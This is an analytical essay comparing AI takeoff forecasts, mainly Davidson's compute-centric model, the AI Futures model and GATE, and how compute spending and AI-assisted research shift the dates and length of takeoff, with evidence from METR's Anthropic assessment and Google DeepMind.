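Suppose the largest training run is four orders of magnitude short of 20% automation and eight short of full automation. Suppose also that developers can increase its share of the world's compute tenfold, and that everything else adds 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

If developers raise the largest run's share of world compute only once takeoff begins, takeoff starts after 10 years and ends with full automation after 17.5. If they raise it immediately, takeoff starts after 7.5 years but still ends after 17.5, because the largest run ends up with the same share of the same world supply. Raising the share early therefore makes takeoff 2.5 years longer.

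Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy describes a trade-off in which a slower takeoff means that full automation arrives earlier, if the compute needed for it stays the same. This happens only if people use the better AI they have during the extra years of a slower takeoff. AI that can do 20% of tasks can help design chips and algorithms, and its earnings can pay for more compute.

Buying more chips has a different effect from concentrating existing ones. If the world had ten times as much compute from now on, and it kept growing at the same rate, takeoff would come 2.5 years earlier and last just as long. But if the early purchases used up money available for later growth, takeoff would also last longer. This could easily happen, since AI spending can grow only about tenfold more before it reaches the FTM's cap.

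How much the share can still rise matters most when the gap is small. The table gives takeoff length in years if the share rises tenfold every three years, which is close to Davidson's central estimate, and if it rises a hundredfold in one year, the fastest rise he can imagine.

| Gap (orders of magnitude) | Room to raise the share (orders of magnitude) | Tenfold every three years | Hundredfold in one year |
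|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

If the gap is two orders of magnitude and developers have equal room to scale, a company that bought most of a year's chips could cross the gap within a year. If developers had already used up that room, crossing it would take five years.

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives several reasons to worry about a fast takeoff. People would have less time to respond to warning signs and to do safety research on AI that resembles the dangerous kind. One developer would also be more likely to gain a decisive lead.

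Scaling up spending early would prevent a sudden jump, but Davidson warns that it might also cause the wake-up and leave less time to prepare. By the estimate above, a wake-up ten years earlier would bring full automation forward by roughly four years, while using up one order of magnitude of the room to increase spending would lengthen takeoff by only 2.5 years. Whether the longer takeoff is worth the earlier automation depends on how much more useful preparation is once capable AI exists.

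Developers have already used much of the room to scale up the largest training run by spending more. Dean's forecast implies that the world will have about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and the largest data center, Colossus 2, has 1.1 million. A 100-day run using all of Colossus 2 would take about 0.8% of the world's annual compute. A run of that size could grow by slightly more than one order of magnitude before reaching Davidson's 10% limit, compared with the three to four orders of magnitude he estimated for 2022. The room is larger if no developer has yet used an entire site of this size for one run. Still, making the largest run 100 times bigger with a single purchase now looks much harder than it did when Davidson wrote.

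### Newer forecasts

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a model the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. The model extrapolates METR's time horizons instead of estimating the compute needed for advanced AI from the human brain. It forecasts when AI could do all of a developer's coding, then when it could match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments. The last stage is superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

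Compute affects these dates through both training and experiments. The model's developers see a significant chance that growth in compute and other inputs will soon slow, as companies reach limits on chip production, investment, hiring and energy. A slowdown would make time horizons grow more slowly than the current trend, while AI's help with research would speed their growth.

With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the developers, the model's median date for full automation of coding is late 2030. His own median is later, mid-2032, mainly because the model could contain mistakes and training data could run short. He gives a 10% chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one after 2085.

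The biggest recent change in these forecasts was a delay of three to five years, which had little to do with spending. The AI Futures Project's previous model predicted a similar milestone in 2027 or 2028. The new model's dates are later largely because it assumes AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding.

The forecasts combine slower compute growth with changes in other inputs, so they don't show how many years the compute slowdown adds. Whitfill and colleagues, who also extrapolate time horizons, found delays of two to seven years, depending on the milestone. The delay would probably be shorter in the AI Futures model, which includes AI researchers and gets most of its progress from software in most simulations.

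The model of takeoff leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. With Lifland's settings, it gives a 43% chance that AI gets from full automation of coding to superintelligence within three years. Lifland raises this to 60%, largely because of the omitted effects. He raises the one-year chance only from 26% to 30%, which makes sense if new chips and factories take time to have an effect. Investment outside software could therefore shorten a takeoff that lasts several years, but would have less effect on one that is already very fast.

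The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also reports that the FTM originally predicted general AI around 2040, but that its median moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s with recent data on compute and algorithms. Comparing growth rates suggests how much of that change is due to spending.

| | Growth the FTM expected before wake-up | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 75% | 92% |
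| Algorithmic efficiency | 25% | 110% |
| FLOP per dollar | about 25% | 28% |

Algorithms account for about four-fifths of the unexpected growth, and spending for about a sixth. Spending may also have contributed to the algorithms' share, since developers find better algorithms by running experiments on the chips they buy.

GATE's median settings give a date of 2034. Its add-ons for undervalued research and uncertainty reduce initial AI investment from 24% of world output to around 15%. Potlogea and Ho's growth figures for the version with all three add-ons are for given levels of automation, such as 40% of tasks, so they don't show how much the date would change.

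Judging by GATE's cost formula, the cut would have a modest effect at first. If the planner is more than doubling the compute stock in a year, spending over a third less on compute reduces new compute by only about an eighth, because the last chips bought are by far the most expensive. The loss would add up if the planner kept underinvesting, and lower research spending would also slow progress. The cut would matter more if GATE's default costs are too high, as seems likely.

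### When AI speeds up its own research

In Davidson's main scenario, takeoff lasts 5 years when AI helps with research and production, and 14 years when it doesn't. In a scenario where AI takes much longer to arrive, takeoff lasts 16 years with AI's help and 64 years without it. Across his scenarios, Davidson estimates that AI's help makes progress through takeoff about 2.5 times as fast.

Faster spending growth saves less time when progress is already fast. In the simplified calculation, raising spending growth from 22% to 40% shortens takeoff by 1.2 years. If AI's research doubled the speed of progress from 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, the same increase in spending growth would save only four months, because it would add proportionally less to the speed and takeoff would already be shorter. If AI also doubled the progress that each increase in compute brings, the increase in spending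 growth would save about seven months.

Progress could even accelerate without more chips. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the total amount of software research ever done. The next doubling will take twice as much work. If the first doubling made algorithms 2.4 times as efficient, which is Davidson's central estimate, the same chips can run 2,400 researchers, who finish the second doubling in ten months. If efficiency rose only 1.7-fold, near the low end of his range, the second doubling would take about 14 months. Software progress would then slow unless someone bought more compute.

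This example leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. In the AI Futures model, experiments increasingly limit progress once AI does all the coding, so faster coding helps less and less. The fastest takeoffs usually happen because AI gets better at choosing experiments, which yields more progress from the same chips.

Evidence from two AI companies conflicts on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research.

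Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

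The two findings could both be right. It is easier to train AI on well-specified tasks than on vague ones, so Anthropic's models may have improved faster on those tasks than they would on a broader index. Anthropic may also use AI more effectively in research. But outsiders can't check METR's explanation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's compute spending also rose about 77% between the second and third quarters of 2026, which makes it hard to separate the effect of AI assistance from that of having more chips.

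Google DeepMind's position is less clear than its report suggests. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that AI helping to build its own successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

If METR is right, forecasts of Anthropic's progress should depend less on spending than the company's history suggests. Google DeepMind's report fits the early part of the FTM, in which human investment contributes more than AI's own research. Spending would still matter in either case, because AI researchers and their experiments need compute.

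### Comparing the estimates

The table collects the estimates of how spending changes affect each model. The simplified FTM calculations leave out AI's help with research.

| Model | Spending change | Shift in date | Shift in takeoff length | Comparable with other FTM estimates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTM | Spending follows the FTM, not Bio Anchors | about 2 years earlier | not estimated separately | yes |
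| Simplified FTM | After wake-up, compute spending grows 40% a year, not 22% | 1.5 years earlier | 1.2 years shorter | partly |
| Simplified FTM | The largest run gets ten times the share of compute before takeoff, not during it | none | 2.5 years longer | partly |
| FTM with recent data | Spending and algorithms both grow faster | about a decade earlier | not estimated separately | no, mostly due to algorithms |
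| GATE | Add-ons cut initial investment from 24% to 15% of output | not estimated | not estimated | no, results are investment and growth |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Compute growth slows after about 2028 | 2–7 years later | not modeled | no, milestones are software tasks |
| AI Futures model | Growth of compute and other inputs slows | not estimated separately | not estimated separately | no, different milestones |
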